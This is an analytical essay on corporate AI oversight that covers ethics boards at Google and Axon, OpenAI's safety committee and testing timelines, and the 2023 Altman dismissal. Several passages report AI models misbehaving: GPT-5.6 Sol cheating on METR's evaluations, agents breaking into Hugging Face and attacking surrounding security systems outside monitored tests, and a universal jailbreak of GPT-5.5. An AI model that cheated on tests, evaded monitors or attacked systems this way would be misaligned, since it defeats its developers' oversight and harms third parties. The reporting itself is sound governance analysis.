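Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. The council was to meet four times that year, discuss difficult issues under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and publish a summary of its discussions. Google did not name any decision that it had to bring to the council, and it did not promise to wait for the council's advice or to explain why it had rejected that advice.

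A dispute about membership ended Google's advisory council before it could meet. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. One member had already withdrawn. Google said the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. A clearer mandate might not have saved the council, since the critics objected to who was advising Google. But no Google product had ever depended on the council for approval, so none needed a new approval route when it ended.

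Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, gave its AI ethics board much more to do. It committed to consulting the board about products that raised ethical questions, though it did not have to follow the advice. In 2019 the board recommended keeping face recognition off body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In 2022, after long discussion, the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Weeks later, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced plans for Taser drones that could be stationed in schools to stop such attacks. Before the announcement, board members had asked the company to hold back. Within days Axon paused the project, and nine members resigned. They objected that the company had gone well beyond the trial the board had rejected and had not properly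 consulted them about the plan.

Smith replied that he had wanted to start a public discussion about an idea that was still far from being a product, and that he regretted the members' decision to leave before the company could address their questions. Part of the disagreement is therefore about when the duty to consult applied. It clearly covered a product, but Axon could argue that it had announced only a proposal. The members could answer that once a company has publicly promised a solution to school shootings, advice against building it is much harder to accept.

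A better trigger would have helped only to a limited extent, because Axon already knew what most of the board thought of a much more modest version, and Smith was clearly responsible for the decision. The mandate didn't specify what he had to do before overruling the board, such as publishing its advice alongside his own reasons. Resigning was the strongest response the members had, and it seems to have had some effect, but they could do it only once.

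### What counts as "safety and security" at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the words "safety and security" determine both when directors must disregard shareholders' interests and which company actions need approval from the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published how it interprets them. Not For Private Gain points out that the company could settle much of the question by publishing the contract and the board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

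A decision to release a model is easy to classify, but many others are harder. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which an executive could reasonably treat as a commercial deal and a safety researcher as a decision about dangerous uses. The amount of monitoring is also hard to classify. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. Directors are allowed to weigh what this costs the shareholders if it is part of the computing budget, but not if it is a safety issue.

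The restructuring agreements also describe the committee's job as overseeing the company's safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. Read narrowly, this means checking that OpenAI has a sound procedure for restarting a test after a security breach, but a committee with a broad view of its approval right would expect executives to ask it before restarting one. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI should have asked the committee before resuming testing on 7 July 2026, and the company has not said whether anyone considered doing so.

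Whoever classifies an issue therefore has a lot of influence. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring after one year, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. These nine might have to decide whether an issue concerns safety before they know which interests they are allowed to consider. Even if they decide honestly, they may tend towards the classification that gives them more discretion.

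The SSC has imposed delays, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it met no resistance when it used its authority, so *OpenAI Report Card* is too harsh in describing it as a body that "technically exists on paper". But Kolter's examples concern releases, where hardly anyone would dispute that the committee has a role. They are weak evidence about its authority over contracts, internal tests and budgets.

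OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, six months before the restructuring, and promised in it to review the document at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, the framework still did not mention that there were now two OpenAI entities, that the SSC belonged to the nonprofit's board, or that the committee could require safeguards and stop a release. Senior staff presumably know these things, but a newer employee who consulted the framework to find out who makes the final decision would get an out-of-date answer.

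The company's second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, overlaps with its first, the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer document applies largely to models that it makes available to others. Only a breach of the newer one exposes OpenAI to penalties under Californian law. The legally enforceable rules may therefore have barely applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

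### Are broad mandates better?

OpenAI could defend the vague wording, since nobody can list new risks in advance. In 2025, a committee listing the events that required its approval would probably not have thought of agents setting up a message board. A mandate for "safety and security" lets it claim authority over such an event as soon as it hears of it. A list also gives teams a way to avoid review. A team that knows the committee reviews models above a certain score has a reason to stop just below that score, or to describe its project as something that isn't on the list.

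In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart described a similar problem in contracts. They argued that parties can't write a contract for every contingency, so it matters a great deal who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. They called this the residual right of control. Applied to oversight, their argument supports broad mandates, but only if someone clearly holds that right. If the rules don't assign it and executives decide by default, a broad mandate gives the committee very little power beyond what management chooses to hand over.

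The cases fit that reading fairly well. Google's council had the broadest subject matter but no decision to make. Axon's board could discuss any product, but the company decided what obligations it had to the board when plans changed. The crews over Iraq had detailed rules about codes, frequencies and who entered first, but precision alone was not enough either. These are only a few cases, though, and all are well known because something went wrong. Some broad mandates have probably worked well without attracting attention.

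The legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that rules take more work to write than broad standards, but standards take more work to apply because somebody has to decide what they mean each time. A rule is therefore worth writing for events that happen often. AI developers release models, start tests with outside users and restart work after security breaches often enough to justify a rule for each. For unusual events, a committee can rely on a general duty to ask when in doubt.

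OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* left the safeguards for models at "Critical", its highest capability level, unspecified, on the understanding that OpenAI would update the framework before any model reached that level. This was sensible in 2025, when nobody knew what such a model would look like. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

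OpenAI had safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments and tighter limits on its network access. Not For Private Gain objected that the company had improvised them instead of taking them from a standard written beforehand. Improvised safeguards may be good, but an overseer has no standard to compare them with and has to judge in the same few weeks what would be adequate and whether OpenAI has done it.

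Someone also has to decide what a broad mandate covers. When one side in an international arbitration objects that the dispute is outside the arbitrators' powers, the arbitrators can normally rule on the objection themselves, subject to review by a court. A safety committee could have the same right to decide whether a matter concerns safety. But it could use that right only if it heard about matters that executives had classed as something else, and part-time directors would soon have more of those than they could read in full. Short notices would take less time than full reviews. A one-line notice about the planned test in India would have let the DSB ask which model Bing was using before users began reporting strange behavior.

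## How reviews come too late to matter

A notice helps only if overseers read it while they can still change the decision. Outside directors usually meet on dates set months in advance, but a test of a new model can go wrong on any day.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how often a scheduled meeting would come in time. Suppose that a board meets every *T* days, and that a danger lasts *L* days before it ends or does its harm, where *L* is less than *T*. If the danger is equally likely to begin on any day between two meetings, then

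chance that a meeting falls within the danger = *L* / *T*.

If a committee meets every 91 days, the chance that a meeting falls during a danger is 13 per cent when the danger lasts 12 days and 75 per cent when it lasts 68. Twelve days passed between OpenAI's restart of its hacking test on 7 July 2026 and the alert that led the company to stop the test. The 91-day interval is illustrative, and a real committee may meet more often.

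Even then, somebody has to put the danger on the agenda. If that happens half the time, the chances fall to about 7 and 37 per cent. Directors also tend to receive their papers some days before the meeting. If staff send them a week ahead and nobody adds to them, a 12-day danger has to begin between 7 and 12 days before the meeting to be in the papers and still be under way when directors meet. That is a five-day window out of 91 days, or a chance of about 5 per cent.

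The board could meet more often, but that would take a lot of the directors' time. To catch a danger that lasts 12 days nine times in ten, it would have to meet about every 13 days. Requiring staff to call the directors whenever certain events occur would take less time, but it works only for events that someone recognises.

The mismatch may also get worse. In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it could already develop and release better models more often than ever. The framework describes a "Critical" level of self-improvement, at which AI speeds up research so much that an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 might take only four weeks. A board that met every 91 days would then meet about once every three generations of models.

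The same framework has a fast track for sending urgent risks to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members management appoints, but it sets no deadline for telling the board's safety committee.

### The last weeks before a launch

Developers have a good reason to review a model just before they release it, because the model keeps changing until then and results from an earlier version may not apply to the final one. But a delay at that point would harm the company's reputation and the customers who have planned around an announced date. These harms are legitimate reasons to avoid a delay, unlike the money already spent on training, which the company can't get back either way. A reviewer therefore needs stronger evidence to justify a delay than they would have needed two months earlier, even though the model is no less dangerous.

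A fixed launch date also tends to shorten testing, because testing comes last. Suppose a company plans ten weeks of training and four weeks of tests. If training takes three weeks longer than expected and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have one week left, even though nobody decided that one week was enough.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people told the Washington Post that safety staff felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. The testers fitted their evaluations into a single week.

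A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best approach. The team had expected this, so it rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. In April the representative agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that if the test results were alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

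The fallback was a good idea because it let leaders act on bad news without cancelling the launch. But it would work only if the testers found any problem within the week and the advisers understood the results almost immediately. Staff expected the model to pass, and the article does not report that the tests missed a danger. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams, and said the company would allow more time in future.

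### How much time testers had in 2025 and 2026

The following April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one of the newspaper's sources, a current tester, who thought this was a time for more caution. By comparison, testers had six months with GPT-4.

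When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which contains a defence of shorter testing. OpenAI planned to rely more on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and to check those tests occasionally with slower work by experts. OpenAI may also have spent some of GPT-4's six months working out how to test such a model at all. So it could do more testing in a week in 2025 than in a week in 2023, although the models also had more abilities to test.

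miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the times that developers and outside testers have published. A Claude model did the research and the author spot-checked it. The table gives the entries for some of the main releases.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the account |
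| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

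Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. Only the GPT-5 review came close. METR received the model four weeks (20 business days) before release and spent three of those weeks evaluating it.

The times don't show a clear trend across the two years. They leave out many models whose developers published nothing, and the developers' own tests, which may start much earlier. But short access limits what outsiders can find. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before its launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

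*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that extra time lets evaluators design tests for a particular model, fix faulty tests and rerun them, so they would miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms. But the developer has to assign staff to support the evaluation for longer, and may have to delay the release.

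Testers may also run out of time to check a repair. Before the launch of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards for any kind of request, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. The repair may well have worked, but the institute was unable to test the final version properly before the launch, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

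More time does not make every evaluation reliable. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable and concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

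On 26 June 2026, METR also wrote that it found it reassuring that OpenAI extensively monitored its internal use of models and had shared the incidents this monitoring revealed. The next month, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion during a test that the monitoring did not cover. An outside reviewer who arrives shortly before a launch can hardly be expected to find such a gap. METR wrote that this kind of evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitors, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

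### The Astra model reaches an unfinished rule

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its framework's unfinished rule for models at the Critical level of hacking ability. The rule's only instruction was to "halt further development" until the company had specified suitable safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out its Astra model being at the Critical level. It announced this the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

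On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the safety framework the company was now rewriting dated from 2023.

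The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The release began two days later (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). That was four weeks after the company first suspected that the model was at the Critical level. A board that met only every 91 days would have had a 31 per cent chance of having a scheduled meeting in those four weeks. None of OpenAI's three announcements mentions the board's safety committee, so they don't show whether it held a special meeting.

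A fair amount of evidence supports the view that this check worked. OpenAI had set the threshold years before it knew which model would reach it. When the tests suggested that a model had done so, the company told the public within a day and slowed down, at what it called "great cost". OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that this may also have been the first time any leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities.

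OpenAI also had evidence of better behaviour. It gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had done. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a good sign, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident, and a model may still misbehave in ways nobody has thought to test.

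The other reading is that OpenAI wrote the rule too late. It had about six months' notice, since in February 2026 it had released the first model it treated as "High" for hacking, the level below Critical. Under its framework, staff should start on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The framework's yearly review was also due in April. OpenAI may have done the review without changing anything, since it had promised only to review the document and "potentially update" it. It had done better in June 2025, when it published its plans for biological risks as its models approached the High level.

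Outsiders had noticed the weakness much earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted when the 2025 version came out, called the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it also said that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document was not "much of a commitment".

It is also unclear how far the framework caused the two-week pause. In August OpenAI gave both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down. In September it said the pause came after the incident, which it had disclosed on 21 July. The pause may therefore have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was at the Critical level. If so, the company stopped training mainly because its models had already broken into another company's systems.

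Both readings are partly right. OpenAI had decided in advance when it would slow down, and it did slow down. But it had not decided what would be enough to continue, so it had to work that out in a few weeks, with a valuable product waiting to be released. A written standard might have led to the same safeguards and release date.

Even a finished standard might have applied too late. The framework requires Critical safeguards during development, but Astra presumably had its hacking abilities for some time before the tests revealed them. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR noted that some serious threats can arise before a model's release and recommended that developers assess them before or during training.

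### Competitive pressure

A company may cut its testing even when everyone there would like more. Suppose two developers each choose between four weeks of testing and one. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice, counting both sales and accident risk.

| | Rival tests for four weeks | Rival tests for one week |
|---|---|---|
| Test for four weeks | 8 | 3 |
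| Test for one week | 10 | 5 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer is better off testing for one week. The rival faces the same choice, so both test for one week and get 5 each, although they would have gotten 8 each if both had tested longer. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen without greed or dishonesty at either company, and replacing either chief executive would not change the payoffs.

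Real developers have more freedom than this. They make such choices repeatedly, so one can slow down and see whether the other follows. Customers may prefer a company they trust, and an accident could cost a developer far more than a few weeks' sales. OpenAI's pause in August shows that a company can slow down on its own, at least briefly.

Still, staff accounts suggest that the pressure is real. City AM linked the shorter tests of 2025 to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet release dates. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Saunders and Leike were criticizing the company's priorities, not accusing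 it of lying. OpenAI's preparedness representative disagreed and said the team had the full support of top executives. Both accounts could be accurate if the executives supported the team but would not move the release date.

Staff find it harder to resist pressure when they don't know what the company has promised. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so "siloed" that the employee could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had followed through, or who was responsible. Staff can feel that a schedule is too tight, but without those details they can't easily show that it breaks a commitment.

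Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions do restrain OpenAI, but the last one ties its minimum standard to the behaviour of its least careful rival. If several developers adopted similar clauses, each could cite another's reduction as a reason for its own.

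Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries. In September he said that developers might need to slow down as AI automates more research and monitoring becomes less reliable, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading developers and for government measures that change their incentives.

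One would expect this from a company caught in the dilemma, though arguing that rivals should slow down too is also convenient for a developer. OpenAI released Astra at the same price as Anthropic's competing model, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI had accepted a few weeks' delay to part of its work, but it has yet to show that it would hold back a finished model for six months while customers could buy a comparable one elsewhere.

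## How a board with the power to act failed to carry out its decision

By November 2023, OpenAI's directors had learned enough to conclude that Sam Altman should not run the company. They knew that choosing the chief executive was their job, and they had the votes to remove him. They dismissed him on a Friday but agreed the following Tuesday to take him back.

### Four votes out of six

The board had six members that autumn. Altman ran the business with Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chair. Ilya Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. The independent directors were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by signing a document, without a meeting or a warning.

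Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said removal had not seemed feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them his 52-page memo as a disappearing email. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

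On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They had exactly the four votes they needed, so one change of mind would have stopped them.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed, a few minutes before the dismissal took effect. They also removed Brockman, who was not on the call, from the board, but wanted him to stay at the company.

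The board gave the public one reason for removing Altman. It announced that, after a "deliberative review process", it had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. The board expected a "seamless transition" to Murati, but Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning, even though Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. He thought a director should have contacted him first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

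Over the weekend, OpenAI told employees that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything about its financial, business, safety or security practices. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) reported that the company blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. McCauley testified that the directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman had been phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). By Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for OpenAI's staff, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

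The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

OpenAI's executives wanted Altman back and a new board. By Sutskever's account, they told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Toner said that a company lawyer warned her that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately, because Altman's dismissal might bring the company down (Fortune (2023)). The warning was legally doubtful, since a nonprofit's directors have to keep its business alive only as far as its mission requires.

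On Sunday 19 November, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. They announced that they stood by their decision and that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They again gave no examples. Murati told Nadella that she would not sign the statement. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, mostly about whether he could return.

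On Monday, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and it offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, and within days more than 750 of about 770 employees had signed, including Sutskever.

On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return as chief executive, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. The other three directors who had voted for the dismissal left. Altman and Brockman did not initially regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer on the board.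 In the message announcing this, Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees or customers (Altman and Taylor, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

### What the WilmerHale review found

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the new board, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and advisers to the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings:

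- The dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. The directors did not act because of worries about whether products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.
- The old board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The directors acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".
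- They acted on "an abridged timeframe". They gave key stakeholders no warning, did not investigate fully, and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns.
- They believed that the dismissal would ease internal management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilise the company.

The finding on Altman's conduct was that it did not oblige the board to dismiss him. A board with broad discretion may still dismiss a chief executive in that case, and the summary includes no judgment on whether this board chose well. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, misread the finding to mean that the board should not have dismissed him.

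McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the board's decision, according to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Three concerned what Altman had told people, or failed to tell them, about safety reviews of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. A fourth was his "foot-dragging" over adding an AI safety expert to the board. These incidents fit the summary's finding on safety if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but no longer trusted what they heard about how OpenAI checked its products. But someone who read only the summary would probably conclude that safety had nothing to do with the decision.

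OpenAI published only the summary, which does not explain what destroyed the trust. Ronan Farrow, a journalist who investigated the episode for the New Yorker, says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had demanded the review as a condition of leaving, and that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. Altman has said he believes that every director who joined after his return received one. A source quoted by the magazine called that "an absolute, outright lie", according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*.

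Mowshowitz's view that the investigation was mostly fake goes too far on the public evidence, because a review meant only to clear Altman would be unlikely to find that the old board had acted within its powers and described its reasons accurately. But McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial. She recalled that Altman had earlier proposed him as a director, and that Taylor himself might have raised his many connections to Altman as a concern. Sutskever, however, testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. A written report would have let outsiders assess the investigation without having to judge the people who commissioned it.

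### Why legal power was not enough

The American executive Chester Barnard argued in 1938 that an order has authority only if the people who receive it accept it. Four members of OpenAI's board could fire Altman, but the board needed hundreds of employees to keep working under someone else. Each employee had to guess what the others would do, because a job and shares at OpenAI would be worth little if most of the staff left.

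Suppose staying is worth 10 to an employee if everyone else stays, and proportionately less if some leave. Leaving is worth 5 if the employee has to find a new job and give up their shares, but 8 if Microsoft will hire the whole team and replace most of the shares' value.

| Share of colleagues expected to stay | Value of staying | Best choice without Microsoft's offer | Best choice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
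| 90% | 9 | Stay | Stay |
| 70% | 7 | Stay | Leave |
| 40% | 4 | Leave | Leave |

Without the offer, employees stay if they expect more than half of their colleagues to stay, but with it, they need to expect more than 80 per cent to stay. Either expectation tends to come true, since people who expect an exodus join it. The decision doesn't depend on their opinion of Altman, so an employee who thought the board was right would still leave if they expected the others to go.

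Several people with doubts about Altman or the company's direction described similar reasoning. Sutskever had written that Altman lied, but withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman's management but wanted him back because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Robertson and colleagues. Campbell, from the AGI Readiness team, signed the letter because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety.

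These explanations came years later, and many other employees probably just wanted Altman back. Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning. Nobody knows how many would have resigned, because the directors backed down first.

The board's failure to explain its decision made a mass departure of employees easier to expect. Friday's statement implied that Altman had done something serious, and Microsoft first wondered about fraud, security problems or ethical violations, according to The American Bazaar. The weekend's message to staff ruled out most of these explanations but gave no other, so employees knew of no reason serious enough to explain such a drastic decision. Nadella testified that he never got clear answers from the directors and wondered whether jealousy was involved.

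Meanwhile, hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman, and many wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Anyone who privately agreed with the board saw very little sign that others did. Shear's appointment then gave employees their third chief executive in three days.

A public explanation, unlike private conversations, would have let each employee know that their colleagues had heard the same reasons and so might also be willing to wait. The directors eventually explained themselves to Murati in private. She texted Altman on Sunday night that they had "walked me through all the reasons", but by then she was trying to get the decision reversed.

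Murati's choice mattered more than most. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a crowd's behaviour can depend on one person. Suppose ten executives would each sign a letter once enough others had signed. The first would sign without any others, the second needs one other signature, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten sign. If the first executive waits for somebody else to sign, nobody signs, although the other nine are as unhappy as before.

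Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought its legitimacy depended largely on Murati's own support. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". On Toner's account, each was waiting for the other to make the dismissal credible. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", which would be a fair reason not to support the decision publicly.

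The number of signatures may also overstate how many employees were content to have Altman back. Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. If she is right, some signed partly because their colleagues had, and their signatures then added to the pressure on everyone else.

### Why the directors kept quiet and hurried

The directors had a reason for secrecy before the vote. In April 2023, Altman and Brockman had suggested that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. Toner testified that D'Angelo's position clearly did not meet the board's agreed standard for a conflict, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. In October, after Toner's paper on OpenAI and Anthropic came out, Sutskever discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it.

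The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the board had reason to act quickly, in a comment that Willison (2023) quoted the day after the agreement. Removing Toner would have left five directors, including Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Altman could have used this temporary majority to appoint friendly directors and make it permanent.

But this plan depended on Sutskever's vote, and by November he was working with the independent directors. He could change his mind again, as he did within days of the dismissal. Gwern's argument therefore explains why the four wanted to act while they agreed, but not why they had prepared so little for the next day. Sutskever himself testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

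Secrecy also does not fully explain how little the directors checked. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. In one section, Sutskever wrote that Altman had misrepresented to her what the lawyer Jason Kwon thought about a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never asked Kwon about this or spoke to the others named in the memo as witnesses, and he did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to do so. Talking to witnesses would have risked a leak, but the reason he gave was that it "didn't occur" to him, because he fully believed Murati. He has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

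After the dismissal, the directors no longer had to worry that Altman would find out, but they still had to protect Murati as a source. According to an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book that Reece (2025) quotes, they felt they could not reveal that she had given them some of their most detailed evidence. They had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team what part she had played.

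Protecting Murati was a good reason to withhold her screenshots, but most of the case did not depend on them. Of the six incidents that McCauley confirmed, only the one about GPT-4 Turbo is known to rest on that material. The directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT's launch. Altman also allegedly claimed that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board, and McCauley knew whether she had said it. The directors could have published both examples on Friday without exposing anyone.

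The board members may have feared a lawsuit, or feared that Altman would answer each example with another innocent-sounding explanation and win the argument. But they had the argument anyway, and they had put forward no evidence. Altman has accepted a small part of the blame. In April 2026 he wrote that he had made mistakes, including avoiding conflict with the board, according to AI Directory.

### What better preparation could have changed

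An agreed successor would probably have helped the board most. The directors had Murati's evidence and put her name in the announcement, but they did not have her support for the decision. They could have asked her beforehand to defend it publicly and stay in the job for six months. If she had agreed, employees would have had somebody to follow, and if she had refused, the directors could have looked for another candidate before removing Altman. She might have told Altman, but she had already given the directors material that could have ended her career at OpenAI if it had leaked.

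Preparing an explanation would have taken little effort, though it might not have been enough. Murati knew the directors' reasons better than almost anyone and still wanted Altman back. But the staff were already in revolt when she heard the full case, and an employee who read it on Friday afternoon would have decided in calmer conditions. In the example above, an explanation that raised the share of colleagues expected to stay from 40 to 70 per cent would have kept people at OpenAI before Microsoft's offer but not after it. A good explanation on the first day might also have made the offer less likely, because Nadella made it partly out of fear that employees would leave en masse.

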